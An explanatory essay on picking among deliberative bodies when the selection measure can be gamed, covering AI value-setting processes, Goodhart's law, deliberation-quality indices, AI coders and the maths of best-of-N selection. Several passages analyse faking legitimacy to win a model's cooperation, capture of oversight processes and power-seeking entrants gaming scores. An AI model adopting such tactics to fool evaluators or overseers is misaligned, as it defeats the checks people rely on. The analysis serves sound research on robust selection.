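# Choosing between deliberative processes when the selection criterion can be gamed

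## What does it mean to choose between deliberative processes?

A deliberative process is a procedure by which a group of people, AI systems or both reasons its way to a decision. Examples include juries, parliamentary committees and citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people chosen by lottery study a question together and then recommend an answer. Such a process usually works inside an existing institution, and nobody asks why it has the authority it has. Occasionally someone has to ask, because several processes could settle a question, they would probably settle it differently, and only one can be used.

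Whoever chooses between deliberative processes doesn't know the most important thing about them, how well each will reason once it has power. They have to judge by appearances, such as who sits on the body, how openly it works, how careful its debates sound, and how its earlier decisions turned out. Authority therefore tends to go to the process that looks best, and if that authority is worth having, people who want it will find out what looks best and imitate it.

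The *selector* is the person, institution or AI system that decides which process gets authority. An *entrant* is a process competing for that authority, or the people or AI systems behind it. *Quality* means how well a process would reason and decide if it had authority. The selector has to choose before seeing how a process uses authority, and a process that is modest and even-handed while competing may be neither once it has power. "Well" is also a value judgement, so people with different values will rate the same process differently. This disagreement is easy to exaggerate, because hardly anyone wants a process that ignores evidence or sells its votes, and a selector who could reliably screen out such processes would already be doing well.

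A *quality signal* is anything observable that the selector takes as evidence of quality, and the *selection criterion* is the rule for picking a winner from those signals, such as "the highest mark wins". *Gaming* means raising a quality signal without raising quality. Suppose a selector gives marks for hearing expert witnesses, and a commission that never used to call any starts calling them, listens, and corrects some of its conclusions. This isn't gaming, even if the commission did it purely for the marks, because its deliberation improved. A commission that settles its conclusions in private and then calls the same witnesses is gaming, though its transcript may look identical.

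*Optimization pressure* is the amount of search, effort or competition directed at scoring well on a criterion. It is low when two entrants each write one proposal, and high when one entrant has an AI system draft ten thousand proposals, marks them all against the published criterion and submits the best. The most worrying entrants are *power-seeking* ones, which want the authority for their own ends and will take on whatever appearance gets selected.

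### Who does the selecting

A government that wants an answer to a contested question might have to choose between a citizens' assembly and an expert commission. *Why focus on deliberative processes?* argues for the assembly. Its members have no donors or re-election to worry about, they get time, pay and expert testimony, and they are chosen by lottery so that they resemble the population they decide for. The paper argues that together these properties make such assemblies harder to manipulate than most democratic alternatives and more legitimate than most expert-driven ones. It was written by advocates who have helped Meta and OpenAI pilot such assemblies, so it is not a disinterested source.

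The argument about donors and elections seems right, since nobody can campaign for a seat that a lottery fills. But somebody still words the question, writes the briefing papers and picks the witnesses. A government that already knew which answer it wanted could run a perfectly fair lottery and steer the assembly through the briefing papers. The advocates also hold that these assemblies are most valuable where politicians or chief executives have a conflict of interest and so should not decide themselves, but in those cases that same politician or executive often picks the process.

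AI companies face a similar choice when they decide who sets the values of their models. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 revision, which organises the guidance around five underlying values. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude "directly shapes Claude's behavior", according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) includes his remark and also reports an anthropologist's warning that using religion to set AI values can favour some traditions and distort others.

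In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want to align powerful institutions and AI systems with "the will of humanity", which they picture as a table with a row for every human being, recording that person's considered preferences among possible futures. They acknowledge that making any single decision from the table requires an aggregation function, a rule for combining the rows, but they take no firm position on which rule is right. This leaves a major choice open, since different rules can produce different decisions from the same table. If the rule is a weighted average, for example, someone has to choose the weights.

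OpenAI has tried something more modest. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers to prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. That figure is a fairly weak signal of the Spec's quality because the model had earlier been trained on human preference data. OpenAI thinks this training likely influenced how the model read the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from the model rather than the document. Where the people and the model disagreed, OpenAI tried two ways of drafting changes to the Spec. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed edits. In the other, a model proposed edits, tested them, and kept those that raised agreement with the survey participants. This second method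 puts optimization pressure on the agreement signal, even though nobody was trying to cheat.

OpenAI's internal review then adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside, so the company made the final decision after the public had supplied rankings. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the limitations of the exercise, and it did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood them. Anthropic has instead held conversations with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) expresses the company's hope that these talks "might inform" such things as the content of Claude's constitution. Anthropic is also the selector in its process, since it chose whom to meet first and will choose what to take from the meetings.

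The selector can also be an AI system. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, and where the parties Claude answers to disagree about safety, Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes get the final say". Claude may still object openly and may refuse to take part in what it finds abhorrent. To follow this instruction, Claude must be able to tell a legitimate process from one that only resembles it. For judging attempts to gain or use power, the constitution offers questions about process (are the methods widely recognised as fair?), accountability (do courts, elections, a free press or other overseers act as a check?) and transparency (does it happen in the open?).

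These are sensible questions, but a determined impostor could stage everything they cover. Someone who had stolen the model and wanted its cooperation would have good reason to supply minutes of a meeting, the result of a vote and a letter from an oversight committee. Claude would struggle to check these because, as Askell and Carlsmith point out in discussing when it should act on its own judgement, it often has little context, cannot always verify what people tell it, and may be the target of deliberate deception. They also remark that secrecy is often a sign of an unfair process. That seems right, but openness is weaker evidence of a fair one, because once everyone knows that openness earns trust, people with something to hide will be open about everything else.

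Critics have asked the same questions about Anthropic. An analysis on the legal-affairs site Lawfare warns against mistaking transparency for "institutional legitimacy" and argues that Anthropic's framing overstates how legitimate the constitution is. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, complains in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the constitution includes little about how Anthropic will let others hold the company to its aims. Outsiders can confirm that a company has published a constitution much more easily than they can tell whether anything would happen if the company ignored it.

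The largest proposed choice of this kind is how to conduct the long reflection, a period in which humanity settles what it values before taking irreversible steps such as spreading to the stars. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea, including interviews with the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill and the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, which puts the length at perhaps tens of thousands of years. The philosopher Toby Ord describes the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage quoted at the start of the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* gives his estimate of its length as "centuries (or more)". MacAskill would have AI systems supply the arguments while people make the judgements, at least for a long time, and thinks it would be reckless to tell capable AI systems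 to work out what is right and then do it. He hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge. He leaves open how to structure the reflection, calling the question "super important" and asking for more work on it. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, doubts that careful and well-meaning thinkers are likely to end up in control. If Gloor is right, much depends on who runs the reflection and how they are chosen.

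### Ten bodies and one job

As a simplified case, suppose a founding assembly of delegates from many countries must give one body authority over the values that a powerful, nearly finished AI system will act on. (People dispute whether picking a body is any easier than writing down the values directly.) Ten bodies apply. Four of them are a citizens' assembly, a commission of scientists and philosophers, a council of religious leaders, and a panel of AI systems under a human chair. The other six are mixtures of these.

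The assembly gives all ten bodies the same trial question, and a panel of judges scores the record of each body's deliberation from 0 to 100. Everybody sees the scores, and the body with the highest score wins. Each body also has a quality, which we can picture as a number on the same scale, but the assembly never sees it. Some of the ten bodies want the authority for their own ends, and the assembly does not know which ones or how many.

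The assembly has to publish its criterion, because delegates who answer to many countries can hardly choose by a secret rule. All ten bodies therefore know what the judges reward before the trial begins. The choice is also very hard to reverse, because the winner will control the values of a system that could help it stay in power. In most respects, a real choice would be harder than this example. Quality is not a single number, and delegates would spend months fighting over what the judges should score.

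The assembly can pick badly because of chance, strategy or capture, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

A worse body can outscore a better one by chance, without anyone gaming the test. A body of quality 60 scores 85 because the trial question happens to fall in a field its members know, while a body of quality 75 has a bad week and scores 74. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. Height correlates only loosely with ability, so the tallest candidate will often not be the best player. The paper treats this as the easiest kind of failure to beat and advises "just use Bayes!", which in practice means expecting a top scorer to be worse than its score suggests, and marking the score down more when the test is noisier. This is good advice, but if all ten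 scores are equally noisy and the assembly knew nothing beforehand to separate the bodies, the discount shrinks every score towards the average and leaves the ranking unchanged. The assembly trusts its winner less but still picks the same one. To pick a better one, it needs more trials, so that good and bad luck can average out.

More trials do not help much against strategy. A power-seeking body of quality 30 can study the judges' past marks, rehearse, script a disagreement followed by a gracious change of mind, and score 90. It will do the same in later trials, probably better with practice, so averaging the scores will not remove the error. The assembly would need a trial in which a bad body has to work harder or give up more than a good one to do well, and publishing a marking scheme does not ensure this.

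In a capture, the winner changes the criterion or the judges. Friends of the same body of quality 30 join the judging panel, or they persuade the drafting committee to give double marks for a feature that only their body has. Its score of 90 is then accurate under the new rules. However often the assembly reruns the trial, the panel will confirm the result. A cleverer test won't help either if the captured panel marks it.

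Askell and Carlsmith provide for something close to this. If a person or group inside Anthropic tries to bypass the company's official processes for deciding how to train and correct Claude, they stop being legitimate principals, and Claude's priority on safety no longer requires it to support their oversight. Bypassing is the easier case because Claude can still compare the group's actions with the official process. If a group instead changed that process through a series of valid votes, Claude would find the problem much harder to notice. It might still detect the problem by asking the question about accountability, provided that some check outside the group had survived.

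One kind of failure can also lead to another. A body that won by luck has as much reason as any other to rewrite the criterion before the next round, and a body that won by faking has more, because an honest reassessment could reverse its win.

### Goodhart's law

What happens to the assembly's score is usually called Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made it popular. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* cites Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities for the familiar wording, "when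 a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The psychologist Donald Campbell had made much the same point in 1976 about school tests, which may be informative about a school that teaches for general competence but become less so once the school teaches for the test.

Before the founding assembly announced its contest, bodies that argued carefully also tended to keep careful records, so an observer could fairly infer careful argument from a careful record. But nobody was awarding power for careful records then. Now that the contest does, some bodies will produce careful records without arguing carefully, and the inference will become less reliable just when the assembly needs it.

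David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The regressional kind is the basketball case, where the measure and the goal are only loosely correlated. In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. Among middling bodies, a tidier record may well indicate better deliberation, but the tidiest record may come from a body whose members were afraid to disagree. The causal kind occurs when someone raises the measure without affecting the goal, as the assembly would if it tried to improve a weak body by sending it better note-takers. In the adversarial kind, opponents game the measure on purpose.

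Chance and strategy both belong on that list. Capture fits it awkwardly, because after a capture the score may track its criterion very well, but the criterion is now the one chosen by whoever captured the process. Goodhart's hedge, "tend to", also deserves more attention than it usually gets. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* cites mathematical work in which the law holds in some cases and fails in others, depending roughly on how often extreme values occur in the goal compared with the gap between the goal and the measure.

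## Which signs of good deliberation can be measured?

The judges in the founding assembly could score each body on who sits on it, what reasons its members give, how respectfully they treat one another, and whether they listen to evidence and change their minds. The judges could also survey the members to see whether their opinions are consistent with one another, ask them months later whether they still stand by the result, or rerun the process to see whether it reaches the same answer.

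Political scientists have built instruments to measure several of these signs. They designed them to study parliaments and citizens' assemblies, not to decide who gets power, so nearly all the evidence on how well the instruments work comes from people who had no reason to game them.

### Reasons and respect

The best-known instrument is the Discourse Quality Index. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) bases the index on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of how people ought to argue. For each speech, coders keep only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen. They then code the speech in seven categories.

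Suppose a town council is discussing its library. Ana says, "We should close on Sundays, because the money we save would pay for longer hours during the week." Ben replies, "Ana has a good point about the money, and I can see the case for closing. But the pensioners who live alone are the heart of this town, and closing would leave them with nowhere warm to meet. It would also hurt everyone who uses the library, because most of our volunteers come from the Sunday reading group and would stop helping. Could we open just for the afternoon?"

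| Category | Codes | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0 if the speaker complains of an interruption, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 for no reason, up to 3 for two or more complete reasons | 2 | 3 |
| Content of justification | 0 for group interests, 1 for neutral, 2 for the common good or the worst off | 1 | 0 and 2 |
| Respect for groups | 0 for only negative remarks, 2 for at least one positive remark | 1 | 2 |
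| Respect for others' demands | Same as for groups | Not coded | 2 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 for ignoring them, 3 for acknowledging and valuing them | Not coded | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0 for holding a position, 2 for a compromise that fits the agenda | 0 | 2 |

Ana spoke first, so she had no rival demand or counterargument to respect. Ben gets more than one code for content because coders record every kind of appeal a speaker makes.

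Ben's near-perfect speech would receive the same codes even if he owned the café next door, did most of his trade on Sunday afternoons, and had made up the part about the volunteers. Steenbergen and colleagues deliberately left sincerity out of the index because coders can't observe what a speaker really wants. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) list sincerity and the substantive quality of the arguments among the index's blind spots.

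The codes are also easy to earn. In a 1998 House of Commons debate that Steenbergen and colleagues scored, an opposition MP raised concerns about pension funding, and the minister replied that the MP "raises an important issue" which was being discussed with actuaries as part of a review. That reply got the top code for respect toward counterarguments. It may have been sincere, but an entrant could teach all its members to talk like this in an afternoon. It could also teach them to give two reasons for everything, to praise each group they mention, and to open with an exaggerated demand so that they can later "compromise" on the one they wanted.

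An advantage of the index is that different people apply it in much the same way. Two of its inventors coded the Commons debate separately and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5%. Some of this agreement was easy to reach because no speaker complained about an interruption, so all 56 speeches got the same code for participation. The two agreed on level of justification 73% of the time.

Agreement between coders doesn't make a measure valid, as Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009) say of their own index in *Conclusion and research outlook*. The usual test of validity is whether the scores predict some outside standard (criterion validity). *Textual indicators of deliberative dialogue*, a review of 67 studies of online discussion, found 123 text-based measures of quality in use. Their construct validity (how well they match the theory behind them) was high, but their reliability was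 middling to low and their criterion validity was low.

No one has established what score is good enough, either. Bächtiger and Lindell quote the political theorist John Dryzek, who calls the index "just a comparative measure". Such a measure would let the founding assembly rank its ten bodies, but not judge whether the best one was fit for the job.

### AI models as coders

Coding speeches by hand is slow, so researchers have started using AI models to do it. *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2026) compared the scores that two trained people and a panel of four models gave 200 short speeches from Commons debates on public safety, using three of the index's categories. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement between the two people was 0.78 on justification, 0.94 on respect for groups and 0.48 on counterarguments.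 The panel's agreement with the lead coder was 0.74, 0.89 and 0.48. The models did about as well as a second person, and both had trouble judging whether a speaker had engaged with the other side.

Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, got worse results with harder material. They had six models score 100 transcripts of committee meetings in the Israeli parliament, in passages of up to 1,500 words. On a similar scale, the models' agreement averaged 0.40 on the Discourse Quality Index and only 0.08 on level of justification. The long passages may be part of the reason, since a single score for several people's arguments depends on whose reasons the scorer counts. The models agreed much more, at 0.83, on "procedural decorum", a category in one of the alternative scoring schemes that the team had an AI model write. A selector relying on AI coders would therefore get the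 most consistent scores on politeness, which is also the easiest sign to fake.

Shizgal and colleagues also checked the scores against an overall rating of each meeting and found a correlation of 0.59 for the Discourse Quality Index. But the overall rating came from another AI model, which labelled every run of three turns as good or bad deliberation. That model matched human labels on 82% of 50 test exchanges, after the team had thrown out the exchanges on which the humans disagreed. The correlation therefore shows that two ways of rating a transcript roughly agree, but not whether the committees with better scores wrote better laws.

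Some researchers already treat such scores as the outcome to improve. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) used an AI judge's scores on an adapted version of the index as its primary measure of success, after checking a sample of 108 messages by hand. That is reasonable in an experiment, but tuning a discussion tool to raise the scores would put optimization pressure on them.

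A transcript can score well and still lack much of what people want from deliberation. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) ran groups of five AI agents through 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. The AI groups averaged 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure related to the Discourse Quality Index, compared with 2.98 for people at a Europe-wide forum. But the agents rarely defended incompatible positions or challenged each other's basic framing. They mostly elaborated politely on a view they already shared.

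### Whether opinions hang together

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) uses a survey of the members instead of the transcript. For its Deliberative Reason Index, each member sorts roughly 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", then ranks a handful of policies. One citizens' jury considered the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. Its members sorted statements such as "The most important use of the Bloomfield Track is for tourism" and ranked policies that ranged from surfacing the road to closing it.

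The idea is that people who see an issue the same way should want similar things done about it, and people who see it differently should disagree about policy to about the same degree. For every pair of members, the researchers calculate *c*, the correlation between their answers to the statements, and *p*, the correlation between their policy rankings. Both run from −1 to 1. In the form that Flechtner gives, the index is then

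DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average of |*c* − *p*| over all pairs)

In a group of three, one pair might have *c* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.5, a gap of 0.1. Another might have 0.2 and −0.4, a gap of 0.6, and the last 0.1 and 0.3, a gap of 0.2. The average gap is 0.3, so the group scores 0.4. A perfect score is 1, and random answers score near 0. Members can do well without agreeing, because two people who disagree strongly about the considerations and equally strongly about the policies count as perfectly consistent.

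The Queensland jury's index score rose from −0.07 before its discussions to 0.49 afterwards, and scores improved in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied. In a Swedish experiment, two groups that deliberated improved, while a control group that only filled in the survey did not. This is good evidence that the index measures an effect of deliberation. These studies don't test whether groups with higher scores go on to make better decisions.

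A group could get a high score by agreeing on its answers in advance. If all the members memorise the same answers, *c* and *p* are both 1 for every pair, and so is the index. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that this conformity would raise the score, but reply that members answer in private and so gain nothing socially by conforming, and that pairs who kept disagreeing also became more consistent. I find this convincing for a research forum, but in the founding assembly's contest, members would gain the authority by conforming.

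A more careful entrant would script two opposed camps. Members of the same camp would match on everything and members of different camps would be opposites on everything, so every gap would still be zero and the group would score 1 while visibly disagreeing. It should also pass the check in *deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026), a software package that shuffles the survey data to test whether the links between considerations and preferences could be due to chance. The package can also generate AI answers to a survey for an assigned role, such as a surfer who "likes the ocean". This feature is meant for research, but it would also help someone draft the scripts.

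If the selector rewards improvement instead of the final score, members can answer carelessly the first time. An entrant could also try to influence the questionnaire, because statements with obvious policy implications would make almost any group look consistent. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, explains that researchers usually draw the statements from long interviews and media coverage, and that the method lacks standardisation.

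Even a score that hasn't been gamed may not predict how well a body will deliberate once it has power. Niemeyer and colleagues found that on complex issues, the prospect of directly affecting policy may make a group reason worse unless it has first spent time building trust and agreeing on how to work together. They suspect that people close to power start acting strategically. They point to the 2004 citizens' assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia, whose members were pressured late in the process to join a consensus that would have more influence on the coming referendum. A trial with nothing at stake would not reveal this effect, but the stakes in the founding assembly's trial would be high enough to encourage coaching.

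### Membership, changes of mind and repeat runs

A selector can check whether a body resembles the population in age, sex, region and so on. Unless somebody independent draws the members by lot, an entrant can fill every quota with sympathisers. Measuring the diversity of opinion directly seems better, and Flechtner does so by taking the average distance between members' survey answers. Human assemblies started at about 18.8 on this measure and the AI groups at about 6.5. The AI groups' gain on the Deliberative Reason Index was also small, at 0.029 against 0.099 for people, even when their instructions spelled out the norms of good deliberation. (The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.)

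Flechtner then gave the agents personas based on clusters of real people's answers. Their diversity score rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, but their Deliberative Reason Index did not improve. This was a pilot of 60 discussions on three topics, and nobody was trying to cheat, but a few paragraphs of instructions were enough to raise the diversity score well above that of real assemblies.

Changes of mind are weak evidence of good deliberation. Niemeyer and colleagues note that opinions also shift when a group polarises, as members push one another towards an extreme. A strategic entrant can also fake shifts by having members exaggerate their opening views and then move to a conclusion they agreed on beforehand. Openness to evidence is no harder to fake, since a body can call witnesses after it has settled its conclusions.

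We can measure how often a process reaches the same answer by running it again, which costs much less with AI systems than with people. If ten runs give the same answer, luck probably didn't decide it. But a body with a fixed conclusion will give the same answer more consistently than one that actually deliberates, and an honest body might well reach different answers on a closely balanced question. The operator of an AI process can also make the runs more alike by reducing the randomness in the models' output, without improving the answers.

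### Endorsement and the Habermas Machine

Participants' approval looks harder to fake, because the entrant has to please real people. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind AI system that Tessler and colleagues described in 2024, is designed to win that approval. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements meant to represent the whole group, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule uses those predictions to pick a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

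More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to ones written by human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator.

Flechtner objects that these results don't show whether the group reasoned its way to common ground or a machine found wording everyone could accept. Giving participants a survey like the one behind the Deliberative Reason Index, before and after the process, would help to tell which happened. This seems right, though sometimes a group only needs wording everyone can accept. Flechtner also doubts that models which struggle to produce coherent rankings of their own can predict other people's. That argument is weaker, since predicting what people will like is a different skill and the participants did like the results.

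Because the system chooses statements for their predicted approval, high approval shows a selector that the prediction works but gives little evidence of whether the statement is wise. An entrant without such a system can raise approval more crudely by keeping its recommendations vague, treating its members generously, and sending the survey before anyone has seen the consequences.

Asking participants later helps with the last of these. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter". In early 2021, after the government had diluted or dropped many of the proposals, the members rated its response to them 3.3 out of 10 on average. Their rating was informative because they had seen what happened. The founding assembly would have to wait just as long for a similar rating, and by then its winner would control the AI system.

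### Spotting hidden motives

Perhaps the judges could tell which members had an agenda. Dunbar, Burgoon and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations*. They put 109 students into 22 groups, each of which had to hire the best of several job candidates after a five-minute video discussion. In every group, two members were "spies" whom the researchers had told to get a bad candidate hired. The other members did not know there were spies.

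The spies won in half of the groups. Afterwards, the honest members rated the spies' trustworthiness at 3.67 on a five-point scale and one another's at 3.92. This gap came from the groups in which the spies lost. In the groups where the spies won, the ratings did not differ significantly.

Software did little better. The researchers measured six features of each speaker's language, such as complexity and hedging, and tried every combination of them. The best combination classified 63.6% of speakers correctly, but labelling everyone honest would have been right 60% of the time. The course of the conversation was more revealing. Successful spies tended to wait for someone else to praise the bad candidate and then echo it. In four of the ten groups with successful spies that the team analysed for this, an honest member was the first to speak well of that candidate.

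These were short conversations between strangers with a five-dollar bonus at stake, and judges who had hours of transcript and had been warned might do better. But the spies had no training and no time to plan together. Dunbar and colleagues could find the echoing pattern only because they knew who the spies were.

### Forums for show

A sponsor can manipulate a deliberation even when the members are sincere. In 2007 the British government hired a research company to run day-long public meetings about building new nuclear power stations. Greenpeace complained about the material given to participants, and the market research industry's standards board later upheld the complaint, finding that the information was unbalanced enough to risk leading people towards a particular answer. A coder reading transcripts of those meetings could still have found plenty of justification and respect, because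 the problem was in what participants had read before they spoke.

For this reason, the evaluation guidelines published in 2021 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, cover more than the discussion. The OECD asks evaluators to examine how the organisers designed the process and framed the task, how the members experienced it, and what influence the recommendations had afterwards. Evaluators rely heavily on documents and on surveys of members and organisers. The guidelines are harder to game by rote because they give evaluators a checklist to apply with care and no scoring formula. But a sponsor can prepare tidy documents, and members who never saw the omitted evidence will report in good faith that the briefing was balanced.

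The guidelines also sensibly call for independent evaluators, but the founding assembly then faces another choice of the same kind, because it has to decide who counts as independent. The sponsor often picks and pays the evaluator, and an evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason to judge the process favorably.

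## What happens to a measure when entrants compete on it?

With some coaching, an entrant can fake most of the signs of good deliberation. The founding assembly may still want to use the scores, because even heavily gamed scores can favour the better entrants. Whether they do depends on how much more some entrants game than others, and on whether the good or the bad ones do most of it.

### The top scorer's expected quality

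We assume that each body's score is its quality plus the points it gains by gaming. We measure both from the field's average, since points that all ten bodies gain equally don't change who wins. We also assume that both follow bell curves (normal distributions), and we use units that give quality a standard deviation of 1. Gaming has a standard deviation of *s*, and its correlation with quality is *r*. A negative *r* means that worse bodies tend to game more.

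The variance of the scores is then 1 + *s*² + 2*rs*. On average, the highest of *N* scores lies *m* standard deviations above the middle of the field, where *m* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws, *m* is about 1.54. To estimate the winner's quality from its score, multiply the score by the covariance of quality and score, which is 1 + *rs*, and divide by the variance of the scores. This gives

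winner's expected quality = *m* × (1 + *rs*) / √(1 + *s*² + 2*rs*)

These are the results for ten bodies. The last column converts them to the assembly's scale, assuming a mean quality of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Spread of gaming (*s*) | Correlation with quality (*r*) | Winner's expected quality | On the assembly's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.54 | 65 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.09 | 61 |
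| 3 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 61 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.49 | 55 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.29 | 47 |

Drawing lots would give 50. In the fourth row, gaming varies three times as much as quality and accounts for nine-tenths of the winner's lead, yet picking the top scorer still beats drawing lots by about five points. In the last row, the assembly runs a trial and pays a panel of judges, but gets a worse body than drawing lots would have given it.

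Selecting on the score beats a lottery if 1 + *rs* is positive and does worse if it is negative. It is always positive when gaming varies less than quality (*s* below 1), but when *s* is 3, it is negative for any correlation *r* below −1/3.

Adding entrants magnifies the result but doesn't change its sign. With 10,000 entrants, *m* rises to about 3.85, and the winner's expected quality in the last row falls from 47 to 43. The growth in *m* is slow because *m* cannot exceed √(2 ln *N*), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse how AI systems pick among their own answers.

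Even without deliberate gaming, a contest favours the entrant whose score most overstates its quality. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers ten bidders for an item worth the same to all of them, one of whom knows its exact value. If they all bid their estimates, the informed bidder wins only when the other nine all guess too low, about one time in 500. Similarly, if the assembly's ten bodies were equally good, one whose score exactly matched its quality would almost never win.

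Making the test less noisy helps. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) proves that when a selector accepts a fixed share of candidates, less noise always gives a better set of winners. With a fixed pass mark, however, extra noise can raise the average quality of those who pass even as the selector makes worse mistakes. A selector with a pass mark therefore shouldn't judge its test by the quality of the candidates who pass.

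A negative correlation between quality (the goal) and gaming (the error) isn't always bad, either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* derives the same ratio of covariance to variance and observes that a negative correlation raises the quality one should expect at a given high score. This is true in the case the paper studies, where quality varies more than gaming. A high score must then come mostly from quality, which also has to make up for below-average gaming. When gaming varies more than quality, a negative correlation lowers the expected quality.

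### Gaming with a long tail

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what happens as a selector keeps only the top 10% of scores, then the top 1%, and so on. Most of its results assume that the error in the measure is independent of the goal (an *r* of 0). The paper finds that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare, so it matters that bell curves have few extreme values.

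Suppose one body has quality 60, another has quality 30, and the judges' marks have no upper limit. To reach any given mark, the worse body needs 30 more points from gaming. If gaming follows a bell curve, those extra points become less likely as the required mark rises, so the better body's relative advantage keeps growing. If gaming follows an exponential distribution, needing 30 extra points always cuts the chance of success by the same factor, so past a certain point, raising the required mark leaves that advantage unchanged.

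Under a power law, very large values are much more common. Suppose the chance of gaining at least *x* points from gaming falls as 1/*x*⁴. To reach a mark of 90, the better body needs 30 points and the worse one needs 60, so the better body is 16 times as likely to reach it. To reach 1,000, the better body needs 940 points and the worse one needs 970, so the better body is only 13% more likely to reach it. A selector who requires a mark of 1,000 is therefore choosing almost at random.

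El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that quality and score can become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Under the same power law, a body that gains at least *x* points from gaming gains a third more than *x* on average. If both bodies pass 90, the better one gains about 40 points and scores about 100, while the worse one gains about 80 and scores about 110. Choosing the highest scorer among those that pass would then tend to select the worse body.

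When a goal has a limited range and the error follows a power law, harder selection provably becomes harmful at some point. Expected quality rises, peaks, and then falls back towards the average of the field. It doesn't fall below that average, so the selector may gain almost nothing from the contest but does no worse than a lottery. A worse result requires the further assumption that the error has a longer tail for worse candidates. Expected quality can then fall without limit, even if errors average zero at every level of quality.

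One rule of thumb limits how selective one can safely be when errors have long tails. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49%, and if the correlation is 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. By the same rule, picking one body out of ten would require a correlation of about 0.995, and no measure of deliberation comes near that.

The rule is probably too strict for the founding assembly, because it depends on quality having a limited range. If quality has a longer tail than gaming, stricter selection works better. Even where gaming has the longer tail, selection in one worked example went wrong only when the selector kept fewer than about one candidate in four million. Nobody seems to have measured how quality or gaming is distributed among deliberative processes, so the assembly could not tell which situation it was in.

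El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a designer choosing among 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user. The designer's measure is accurate except that it underestimates how addicted the user will become to what the algorithm shows. Across all versions, the measure and the true goal have a correlation of 0.8. The version that scores highest on the measure scores 986 on the true goal, while the best available version scores 56,539. They acknowledge that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems.

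Later work applies this reasoning to a common AI technique in which one model writes *N* answers to a question and a second model scores them to choose one. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pattern (improvement, plateau or return to the average) and shows that selection can fail even when errors are normally distributed. If the errors vary most among the worst answers, picking the highest score from a large enough *N* does worse than picking at random. Such errors are plausible in a contest where honest bodies get roughly the marks they deserve while power-seeking ones get anything from 20 to 95, depending on how convincingly they pretend.

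Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the trouble starts. Applied to this contest, their formula says that the group with the lower average but the wider spread catches up at roughly

*N* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

If honest bodies average 65 with a standard deviation of 5, and power-seeking ones average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the formula puts the crossover at about 90 entrants. This is only a first approximation. An exact calculation, assuming equal numbers of each kind, puts it nearer 1,000. With ten entrants, an honest body would usually win.

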